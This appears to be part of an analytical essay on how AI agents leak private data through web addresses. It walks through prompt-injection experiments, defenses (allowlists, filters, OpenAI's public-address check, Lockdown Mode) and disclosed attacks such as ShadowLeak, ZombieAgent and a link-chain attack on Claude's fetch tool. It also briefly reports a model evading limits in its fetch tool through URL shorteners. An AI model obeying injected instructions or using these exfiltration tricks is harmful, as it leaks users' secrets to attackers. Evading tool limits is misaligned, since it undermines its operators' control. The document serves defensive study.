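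The eBay team built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model from 2024. The agent's context contained a secret API key (a password that one program uses with another), a short system prompt on how to use its tools, and the preview. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The page contained instructions for the agent to make a web request with the key in the address, presented as a routine check. The researchers' server recorded every request it received.

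Lan and colleagues put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They sent the agent to the page either directly or through redirects, and requested the key either whole or in four pieces. This gave 16 configurations (4 × 2 × 2), and they ran each one 30 times.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. It did so in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions called for the whole key, and in 185 of 240 when they called for pieces. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless-looking answer, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed them.

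The team also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server. This confirms that the server counted correctly, but the result was almost certain in advance because harmless pages do not contain the attacker's address and the agent had no other way to learn it.

The figures for split keys contain an error. Lan and colleagues report 0.263 for Leak@1 and 0.158 for Leak@3, where Leak@k is the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears among the first k requests. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. The Leak@3 figure is probably the wrong one, since the Leak@1 figure agrees with the results for the individual configurations, which add up to 63 of 240 runs.

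The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but does not report it, so it is unclear how often an attacker could have reassembled the key. In the paper's worked example, even all four pieces together contain only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

### What the defenses stopped

Lan and colleagues tested defenses on one configuration, with the instructions in the page's body, no redirects and the key in one piece. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

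| Defense | Agent tried to send a request | Request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for telltale words | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
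| Everything together | 0% | 0% |

The warning told the model to treat web content as data and to follow only the user's instructions. The delimiters were tags that marked where untrusted text began and ended. Used alone, they had no effect. Results with the warning alone and with the warning plus delimiters differed by 3 runs out of 30, which could easily be chance.

With the allowlist, the agent tried to send a request in every run, and the allowlist blocked it each time. The program that makes the requests checked each destination against a list of four domains before connecting. Hostile text can change what the model asks for, but it cannot change the list or the program that enforces it, so even a model that obeyed every instruction it read would have produced the same result. For the same reason, 30 runs are enough to test the allowlist, although they give only a rough figure for the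 warning.

The zeros for the three filters are weaker evidence. The first filter refused addresses containing certain words, including "collect", which appears in the attacker's address in the paper's examples. An attacker could use an address without those words. The second refused words such as "secret" and "api_key", which appear in the example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345. Real keys are usually random strings without such words.

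The third filter measured how random a piece of text looks, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is each character's share of the text. It refused any value longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4. In the example key, 14 characters appear once and two appear three times, so H = 14 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 + 2 × 0.15 × log₂(20/3), or about 3.85. The filter would have let this key through. It would also have ignored a four-character piece of any key, because the piece is too short.

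The filter blocked nothing because the agent never tried to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active. But the filter acts after the model has written its request, and they do not mention telling the model about the filter when they describe it. Some other difference in those runs may explain why the agent sent nothing.

### Stronger models and persistent attackers

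Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored the attacker, since the key was in plain view and the system prompt contained no security rules. But they also call their success rates a lower bound, because the injected instructions were simple. The 88 percent rate was measured on one small model under these conditions, so it doesn't show whether a commercial product would be more or less vulnerable.

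They also suggest that more capable models might be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Later experiments mostly contradict this. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake secret and told it to send the secret only to one trusted server. Ten kinds of openly worded attack succeeded in 19.5 percent of trials with Llama 3.1 8B, 10 percent with GPT-4o-mini and none with GPT-4o.

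The researchers then changed the wording so that the secret looked like a routine technical field. Across eight versions of the attack, GPT-4o leaked it in 40 percent of trials, and two versions worked every time. Testing several versions is more realistic, because a real attacker can keep rewording a failed attempt. For one successful approach, the researchers wrote five wordings and calculated that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96 percent of the time. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and 13 attempts to do so failed in all 130 trials. The attack also failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

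The effect of instructions to the model depended on their wording. A confidentiality rule that forbade disclosure "in any form" reduced the success rate of the reworded attacks from 31.9 percent to zero. When the researchers replaced that phrase with a list of specific forbidden acts, the rate rose to 48.8 percent. An allowlist stopped every attack regardless of wording.

Some newer models have done better, with exceptions:

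- In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks that aimed to steal data succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 44.4 percent of cases involving email, and in none involving GitHub or the chat program Slack. For the older GPT-4.1, the rates were 77.8, 22.2 and 100 percent. All of these are multiples of one ninth, so each probably represents only nine cases.
- *Bad Memory* (2026) tested instructions planted in the files where agents keep their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked no credentials in ten trials each, but Opus used a tool without permission in nine of ten. Ten trials are few. An agent that leaked one time in five would still have about an 11 percent chance of a clean record.
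- *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models and many kinds of harm. Attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average, with 8.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

None of these studies repeats the preview experiment, and nobody seems to have published such a test on the strongest models of late 2026. The trend is encouraging, but a company that depends on the model's resistance has to retest it for every new model and every new attack.

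### Where an allowlist falls short

The team behind *Silent Egress* chose evil-collector.net as the attacker's domain because no sensible allowlist would include it, which made the test an easy one. Lan and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead use a hacked site on the list or an approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere, and the Copilot attacks used approved servers as relays. The experiment also covered only web requests, not other ways of sending data, such as the lookups that turn a server's name into a numerical address.

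In the experiment, the agent tried to send the key in every run with the allowlist, so it must still have loaded the hostile page. The list evidently restricted only requests made by the model, not those made by the preview. That is a reasonable division, because the preview fetches an address before the model has read the page, so the page's author has had no chance to get the key added to the address.

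Previews of links in the agent's own messages are more dangerous. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes agents that people talk to through Slack or Telegram. When the agent's message contains a link, the app requests the link's address to build a preview. That request can send out private data without a click, as Copilot's images did, and an allowlist on the agent's machine does not cover it. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed in this way with its default Telegram settings. Users can prevent this by changing one setting to turn previews off.

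As with vLLM, the network should also block the agent's requests to internal addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say this should include blocking the cloud services that provide a server's credentials, unless the agent clearly needs them.

### Links made to look safe

An agent can also try to avoid hostile pages by judging a link before opening it. The text of a link is poor evidence, because the site's owner writes most of it. In the address shop.example.com/lamps?color=white, the owner had to register only example.com and can freely choose the subdomain before it ("shop"), the path after the slash ("lamps") and the parameters after the question mark ("color=white"). A famous company's name in any of those places is not evidence of who runs the site.

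*Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sorts deceptive links into 11 kinds. In the main experiment, a compromised travel assistant recommended a link to a second agent, which judged the link's risk. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tried each kind of link ten times with no added defense and ten times with each of three defenses from earlier research.

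| Kind of link | Average success |
|---|---|
| Famous name with a letter added or changed, or with part of it repeated (three kinds) | 80–93% |
| Meaningless domain name with no disguise | 77.5% |
| Reassuring words in the subdomain, path or parameters (three kinds) | 52.5–75% |
| Famous name in the path | 72.5% |
| Famous name with a lookalike letter from another alphabet | 60% |
| Bare numerical address | 55% |
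| Famous name in the subdomain | 17.5% |

The agent accepted the undisguised link more often than seven of the ten disguised ones, so most disguises were unnecessary against this agent. It usually accepted the undisguised link even though the link's name was meaningless and the agent had no information about the site.

Two of the three defenses raised the average success rate of the attacks, from 50.9 percent without any defense to 82.7 and 83.6 percent. These increases are too large to be due to chance. The third defense lowered the rate to 47.2 percent, but this is a difference of only 4 in 110 trials and may be due to chance. Results also depended heavily on the model. In a different arrangement of agents, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 94 percent of the links, DeepSeek-Reasoner 51 percent and Qwen-Plus 27 percent.

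### MalURLBench and its filter

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test from an overlapping team. It contains 61,845 links made by disguising the addresses of real malicious sites to suit ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather. The sites are of seven types, including phishing and malware sites. All the disguises are in the subdomain, path or parameters. Some imitate a known site, and others contain a claim in plain words, such as that the site is a popular delivery service. The claims had an average acceptance rate of 71.5 percent, against 60.9 percent for the imitations.

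The team tested 12 models. If a model accepted 10 percent or less of the links in a given situation, another model analyzed the failures and rewrote the disguises, for up to ten rounds. The table gives each model's average over the ten situations.

| Model | Accepted at first | Accepted after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30% | 36% |
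| DeepSeek-Coder | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | Not needed |
| DeepSeek-Chat (V3.1) | 85% | Not needed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | Not needed |
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | Not needed |
| Mistral-Small | 98% | Not needed |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nearly 100% | Not needed |

Kong and colleagues report a range of 32.9 to 99.9 percent, which includes the rewritten links and so describes a persistent attacker. *Silent Egress* did not test that case. The first column is a better guide to a link that nobody has tuned to the model.

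"Accepted" means that the model's written answer approved the link. The team opened only three of the sites with a real browsing agent, and all three loaded. The prompts told the model to look out for attacks, but some also called the link "official" or "trusted", so part of the acceptance rate may reflect trust in that description instead of a misreading of the address. The disguise still had an effect in a small comparison using Llama 3 8B, which accepted 15 to 20 percent of links without a structural disguise and 60 to 75 percent with one.

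Kong and colleagues also built URLGuard, a filter that checks a link before the agent may open it. They trained Llama 2 7B, one of the models most likely to accept malicious links in the test, on only 280 links, half of them malicious. All the malicious examples imitated the disguises for online shopping, and the team tested the filter on the other nine situations. Acceptance of malicious links fell by 81 percentage points on average, to about 17 percent. It fell to zero in four situations but was still 61 percent for music recommendations and 70 percent for weather.

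The team measures URLGuard's success only by how much it reduces acceptance of hostile links, so a filter that refused every link would get a perfect score. A retailer would also need to know how many links from genuine suppliers the filter blocks.

### The price of suspicion

Other studies did count false alarms, and found many. In *FraudSMSWalker*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed nine agents text messages and the pages they linked to, with the addresses hidden. The agents, including one on GPT-5.5, caught 64 to 90 percent of the frauds but cleared only 13 to 30 percent of the legitimate cases. The most accurate agent was right 51 percent of the time, slightly less often than a program that called everything legitimate. Hiding the addresses removed a useful clue, so these agents might do better in ordinary use.

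Developers can use the system prompt to shift the balance between missing phishing and blocking legitimate email, sometimes by a large amount. In Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), 11 models decided whether to follow links in emails. GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1 percent to 97 percent of the phishing emails, depending only on the system prompt. With the most cautious general prompt, the models missed an average of 7 percent of phishing emails but blocked 57 percent of legitimate ones.

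With a more specific prompt to compare the sender's domain with the link's, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7 percent of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of legitimate ones. An attacker can easily satisfy this rule by using the same domain for both, and the detection rate fell to 30.1 percent on phishing emails that did so. The rule also blocked 72 percent of a separate set of legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, as a supplier's email might when sharing a document.

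Recent models are much better at recognizing fraud, but they don't always act on what they recognize. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites and tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97 percent of the scams. When the user asked for a purchase or some other task on the same sites, the agents completed the harmful step in between 11 percent (Luna) and 35 percent (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of attempts. A one-sentence warning, tested on three of the models, cut this rate by 24 percentage points and the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3. Hiding the address changed little, which suggests that the agents relied mainly on the page itself.

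An agent can also recognize a phishing site too late. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 opened a fake login page, entered the user's password and then correctly explained that the domain was a forgery. When given 1,200 words of security guidance, it flagged the link before opening it. 1Password sells a password manager and wrote both the test and the guidance, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

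### Judging a link and limiting a request

When an agent judges a link, it is predicting where the link leads, and the attacker writes much of the evidence it relies on. If the prediction is wrong, the judgment does nothing to reduce the harm, but limits on the agent's requests still apply. These limits can restrict which servers the agent may contact, what data its requests may contain, and whether it may log in or pay.

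A site's reputation does not determine whether a request to it will leak confidential data. Suppose the retailer's agent opens a malicious link in a process that has no passwords or confidential prices and cannot reach the internal network. The attacker learns that somebody visited and can return a hostile page, but gets no secrets from the request. If the agent instead requests a page from the lamp supplier's genuine website, using an address that contains a competitor's confidential quote, the supplier receives the quote. The link would pass every check of the site's reputation.

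Lan and colleagues therefore recommend controls outside the model, including provenance tracking, which could flag a request influenced by a web page even if the data in the request looked harmless. An allowlist will not stop an agent from paying too much at an approved shop, so the agent's judgment and human approval of large payments are still useful.

The retailer could use an allowlist because it knows its suppliers and can add a new one in a minute. A research assistant that has to open whatever a search returns needs a different rule, as does Copilot's page-reading tool.

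## Fetching only links already public: OpenAI's safeguard

In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule for ChatGPT that lets an agent automatically fetch an exact web address only if a crawler has already found that address. The crawler, a program that collects public web pages for an index, has no access to anyone's conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address already public independently of a conversation is much less likely to contain private data from that conversation.

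### One page, two addresses

Suppose the retailer's buyer asks ChatGPT to compare desk lamps, in a chat that also contains another supplier's confidential quote. The model requests the lamp page, and OpenAI's software looks up the full address in the crawler's index. It finds a match, so the page loads without interrupting the buyer. The same check applies to images.

Suppose hidden text on a page gets the model to add the confidential quote to the end of the address. The resulting address doesn't match any that the crawler has recorded, so OpenAI's software either directs the agent to try a different website or shows the buyer a warning. The warning includes the address and a note that it may contain information from the conversation. The buyer can still open the link.

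Once a user enters an address in a chat, ChatGPT also accepts it for the rest of that chat, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red.

The check will also stop some harmless requests. The crawler may not have reached the lamp page if the supplier put it online this morning, and the crawler should never find a private link to a shared document. When the check stops a request, the buyer has to decide whether to heed the warning. Relying on that decision is the weakest part of the design, because if the model has encoded the quote, the buyer sees only a meaningless string of characters in the link.

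### Why a list of trusted sites was not enough

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted domains. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without reading them.

The exact-address rule handles redirects fairly well. To send a quote through a trusted site's redirect, the model would have to write the quote into the first address, which would then not match the index. The relay in EchoLeak also needed an address composed this way. If a public address redirects the agent, the server chooses the next address, but the server cannot add a quote it has never received.

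Lists of domains also fail in other ways. Willison noted in 2025 that the default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had a sound list but checked addresses against it incorrectly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* explains that the tool checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer domain that began the same way.

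### From a 2023 report to the public-address check

In early April 2023, Rehberger reported the underlying flaw to OpenAI: ChatGPT could leak private data through image addresses, as Copilot later did. OpenAI had no bug-bounty program at the time, and Rehberger found little interest in a fix. Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft restricted its images with a content security policy (CSP) that May.

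OpenAI's first check, called url_safe, arrived in December 2023. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which labeled the address safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger tried 36 addresses on one server, one for each letter and digit, and that 9 passed for no apparent reason. The iPhone app did not have the check.

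The safeguard allowed any address on certain domains, whatever the rest of the address contained. One was windows.net, where customers of Microsoft's cloud can rent storage and read a log of every request it receives. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how a hostile document could make ChatGPT send a user's recent conversations to such an account. Rehberger had reported this gap in October 2024, and OpenAI closed it around August 2025.

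#### ShadowLeak

By then the security company Radware had found a way to extract data that avoided the image check. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a user connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks for research on the day's emails. Hidden instructions in an email from the attacker make the agent find an employee's name and home address in another email, put them into a URL on the attacker's server, and open it.

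The agent refused Radware's first, direct attempts. Later it sometimes opened the address but left out the personal data. The attack became reliable when the researchers had the model encode the data first, because the software making the request then received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports success in every repeated test, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email with the same wording and gives a success rate of 50 percent. Radware used several versions of the email, which may explain the difference.

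The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than from the user's browser, so a firewall at the user's company could not have detected it. Radware observed no limit on the agent's browsing like the one on images. It reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

#### ZombieAgent

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from altering addresses, so it could open a link only exactly as received. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could get around this by supplying a set of complete addresses, one for each character. ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the private data, without composing any address itself, and the attacker could read the data in the server's log.

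Radware also made the leak persist across chats. If a user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT could save the attacker's instructions in its memory and follow them in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 news story, ChatGPT no longer opened links from emails after the fix, with some exceptions, including links in a well-known public index. OpenAI announced a similar rule later that month. An attacker can write a new address into an email in seconds, but the address doesn't count as public until the attacker has published a page there and a crawler has found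 it.

### What a choice among public pages can reveal

An attacker can still learn something from public addresses, because the private data can determine which one the agent opens. Rehberger pointed this out in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the safeguard, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

Suppose an attacker's site has N pages in the index. When the agent opens one, the server's log shows which. A choice among N pages carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 pages, that is 5.17 bits, so k fetches carry at most k × 5.17 bits. If the agent may not open the same page twice, the limit becomes

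log₂(36 × 35 × … × (36 − k + 1)).

The table compares these limits with the capacity of a single composed address that has room for 200 letters and digits.

| What the agent may do | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Open one composed address | 1,034 bits |
| Open ten of the 36 public pages, repeats allowed | 51.7 bits |
| Open ten of the 36 public pages, no repeats | 49.7 bits |
| Open three of the 36 public pages, repeats allowed | 15.5 bits |
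| Open one of the 36 public pages | 5.2 bits |

In this example, the public-address check therefore reduces what one request can reveal by a factor of 200. These are upper limits that ignore the timing of requests. A real attack would usually reveal less, since the model may refuse or make mistakes and requests may arrive out of order.

Small amounts of data can still be valuable. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, or 19.9 bits, so four fetches could reveal the whole code. Three could narrow it to about 21 possibilities.

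In the post on OpenAI's paper, Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no new request. Either measure would disrupt a scheme that uses one page per letter, because most words repeat letters. But the calculation shows that an attacker with a better scheme would lose only 2 of the 51.7 bits. Banning repeat visits has more effect over a long session. Opening each of the 36 pages once reveals at most about 138 bits, compared with 186 bits for 36 fetches with repeats allowed.

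Reducing the number of available pages also helps less than one might expect. With only the nine pages that passed the check in 2023, each fetch could still carry 3.2 bits. An attacker would need 1,296 indexed pages instead of 36 to double the capacity of each fetch, but a large website could have that many.

Capping the number of fetches proportionally lowers the limit on how much data can leak. In 2023, Rehberger suggested showing only one image, or a handful, per response. A cap on images inconveniences users little, but a research agent may need to fetch dozens of pages. A cap also applies to one conversation at a time, so an attacker could use instructions stored in the assistant's memory to collect a little more data in each new chat.

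### How Claude's fetch tool leaked a name

Paul (2026) found in *The Memory Heist* that Anthropic's assistant Claude used a different rule, with no public index. Its fetch tool would open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it. This blocked addresses that Claude composed itself, but the owner of a fetched page could still make other addresses available by linking to them.

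Paul built a site where each page linked to 27 more, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. The server created the pages on demand. When Paul asked Claude to spell out a name by following the links, it opened ten pages in a row, and the last page's address contained the whole name. Each choice among 27 links carried at most 4.75 bits, so the ten choices carried at most 47.5.

In that test, the user had asked Claude to do it. Paul's first simple injections failed, so he disguised the site as a coffee shop's website with a security check for AI visitors. This version worked, and the server received the user's name, employer and hometown. The information came from Claude's memory, which adds a summary of earlier conversations to every new one. The site showed the false security check only to Claude's fetcher, so a person who opened the link would have seen nothing suspicious.

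OpenAI's check would have made this site useless because ten-character paths with 27 choices at each step require about 206 trillion addresses, far more than a crawler would index. An attacker would have to use a small set of indexed pages instead.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the tool's ability to follow links in pages it had fetched, as Willison (2026) reported on July 15. It paid Paul no bounty because it had already found the problem internally. The fix also removes a useful function. If the buyer gives Claude the address of a supplier's catalogue, Claude can read the catalogue but cannot follow its link to the lamp page. Claude has to find that page through a search, or the buyer has to paste in its address.

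Addresses in the user's message are still a risk in some applications. Willison pointed out in 2025 that developers often paste outside text, such as an email, into the user message sent to the model. The tool would then treat an attacker's address in that text as one the user had supplied. Search results also let the model choose among pages, though an attacker must first get those pages into the results.

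Developers who add the tool to their own software can set further limits. *Web fetch tool*, an Anthropic guide that predates the July change, describes options to restrict the domains and the number of fetches, which had no default cap. The guide warned of a "residual risk" and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

A model may also get around such a rule without any attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude used URL-shortening services to evade limits in its fetch tool.

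### Lockdown Mode

For people who handle especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers an optional setting that blocks most outbound requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organizations such as large companies, schools and healthcare providers. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. Opening a page sends no request to the attacker's server, so the attacker learns nothing from which pages ChatGPT opens.

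The buyer may see last month's price on a stored copy of the lamp page, and ChatGPT may not display the lamp's picture. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says the setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis, and code written in Canvas, its editing window, cannot use the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

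Hostile instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps also stay available if an administrator allows them. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anywhere an outsider might see, because the agent could put private data there. Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, is unaffected.

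Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it does not depend on an AI system's judgment, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker. That seems right, since the default check still allows data to leak through the choice of which public pages to fetch or through a link that the user approves. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that losing some functions was worthwhile for people at elevated risk, but that the mode was not for everyone.

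Lockdown Mode has also failed once. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a way around its restrictions. Content in ChatGPT's HTML preview, which displays web pages inside a chat, could send chats to an outsider by opening a popup window that escaped the sandbox meant to isolate the preview. Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026) explains that in the desktop app, the victim only had to have a conversation. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, and Check Point confirmed the fix.

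| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public-address check | Automatic requests to addresses that contain private data | The choice among public pages, and links the user approves | Uninterrupted access to new or private pages |
| Claude's fetch rule since July 2026 | Composed addresses, and links on fetched pages | The choice among search results and addresses in the user's message | Clicking from one page to the next |
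| Lockdown Mode | Live requests made by browsing or by images | Apps that an administrator allows, and network access in Codex | Current pages, web images, Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads |

The buyer could keep the default check for ordinary product searches and turn on Lockdown Mode for chats that contain confidential quotes. OpenAI lets users of personal accounts turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to remove the protection when a page fails to load.

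### Limits of the public-address check

OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address it requests. A page at a public address can still contain a false price or hidden instructions. Those instructions could change ChatGPT's answer or lead the buyer to a fraudulent shop. So OpenAI also trains its models to resist prompt injection, and says they refuse in most attacks it knows of.

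The check also has to run everywhere a model's output can trigger a request. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying it to ChatGPT, to pages and bookmarks opened in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Canvas and ChatGPT's apps used a similar method, running code in a sandbox where unexpected network requests require the user's consent. The check may be one reason Rahman and Kim's attacks failed on the ChatGPT product.

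Rehberger considers the final practical risk to be that OpenAI may not use the check everywhere, because some of its developers may not know it exists. PromptArmor found an example in OpenAI's log viewer, the website where developers review their applications' logs. An application had flagged a malicious answer and withheld it from the user. When a developer opened the log to investigate, the viewer displayed the answer with its image, and the developer's browser sent out the user's data.

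## Links that models write themselves: scam sites and invented names

OpenAI's public-address check can stop an agent from leaking data in a web address, but it lets through any scam site that a crawler has indexed. In the cases so far, the hostile link or text came from outside the pipeline, but a model can also write a dangerous link itself when a user makes an ordinary request. It may repeat a scam address from its training data or make up a plausible name that an attacker has registered.

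### A script that emptied a wallet

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token on the Solana network. When the user specified the trading site pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the order to an address run by scammers. The code also sent the private key to the user's wallet, which gives anyone who has it control of the wallet. The user fixed several rounds of errors with ChatGPT's help and then ran the program. Within 30 minutes the wallet was empty, a loss of about $2,500.

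*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) traces how this could happen. The trading site is genuine, but it had no official interface for other programs to trade through. The scammers offered their own, described it in nearly the same words as the user's request, and posted the documentation on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. A legitimate service would not have needed the key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction.

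The retailer could make the same mistake with code that has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Suppose one of its developers asks a model for code to look up a courier's delivery prices, but the courier has no interface for this. If the model supplies a scammer's address, the pipeline will send the retailer's password for the courier's service to the scammer every time it runs.

### From scam sites to programming requests

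Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the wallet theft was a rare accident. They took two public lists of scam addresses, with about 188,000 and 120,000 entries, and found 28,570 pages that still loaded. Their test then ran in four steps:

1. A program downloads a scam page and keeps only the visible text.
2. A model reads the text and writes several short programming requests related to it.
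3. Another model, which sees only a request, writes the code.
4. A program extracts every web address from the code, and three scam-detection services check them. One match is enough to count the code as malicious.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout wrote the requests, and the same three models and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code. Across more than 265,000 requests, an average of 4.24 percent of the programs contained a malicious address, with rates from 3.2 to 5.9 percent depending on the pair of models.

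Programmers should not expect to see a scam address in one program out of 24, because the instructions for the second step called for requests that would lead a model to a particular scam page. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models wrote malicious code, 1,991 already named a known scam address or domain, and repeating a user's address is a smaller mistake than introducing one.

Chen and colleagues built a harder test from those 3,150 requests. They kept all 1,159 that named no known scam address and a random 400 of the others, and three people removed 182 that were not real programming tasks. The team gave the remaining 1,377 to seven models released in 2025.

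| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, completed requests only | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

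These rates are higher because every request had already caused four models to fail. They are useful for comparing models, but refusals affect the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so often. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its rate did not differ significantly from GPT-5's.

When the team retested GPT-4o on the same requests in November 2025, its failure rate was 50 percent, down from 100 percent the first time. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some decline was likely even without an update, because the team had chosen requests that had made the model fail, and a few of those failures were probably due to chance.

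### Memory or guesswork

The experiment measured how often models write addresses that detection services flag. Chen and colleagues infer that these addresses come from contaminated training data, mainly because four models from three companies all produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains. They argue that the companies collected the same scam pages from the public web.

Models could also arrive at the same address by guessing, even if they had never seen the scam. In the paper's worked example, the request is for a program that uses a named Bitcoin service. The models turned that name into a web address, usually by adding "api" in front. Grok's code included a comment that the address was an assumption and should be verified. Chen and colleagues don't separate remembered addresses from guessed ones, so the share that comes from training data is unknown. Searching the models'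 training data for the 2,029 domains would help, but the companies don't publish that data.

Removing scam pages from training data helps only with addresses that the model would have remembered, and it is hard to do completely. A search engine can delist a scam site, but the page may already be in a collected dataset, and companies may train later models on the same copy. A programmer might also publish code that contains the scam address, and the next crawl could collect that code as another, seemingly independent example. This loop is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

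### Datasets that are lists of links

Some training data can change after its makers collect it. Large image datasets often consist of links and captions, because storing or sharing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. If a linked domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this *split-view poisoning* in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

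"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1 percent of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because collecting the links had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

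To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no pictures. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60 percent of the time.

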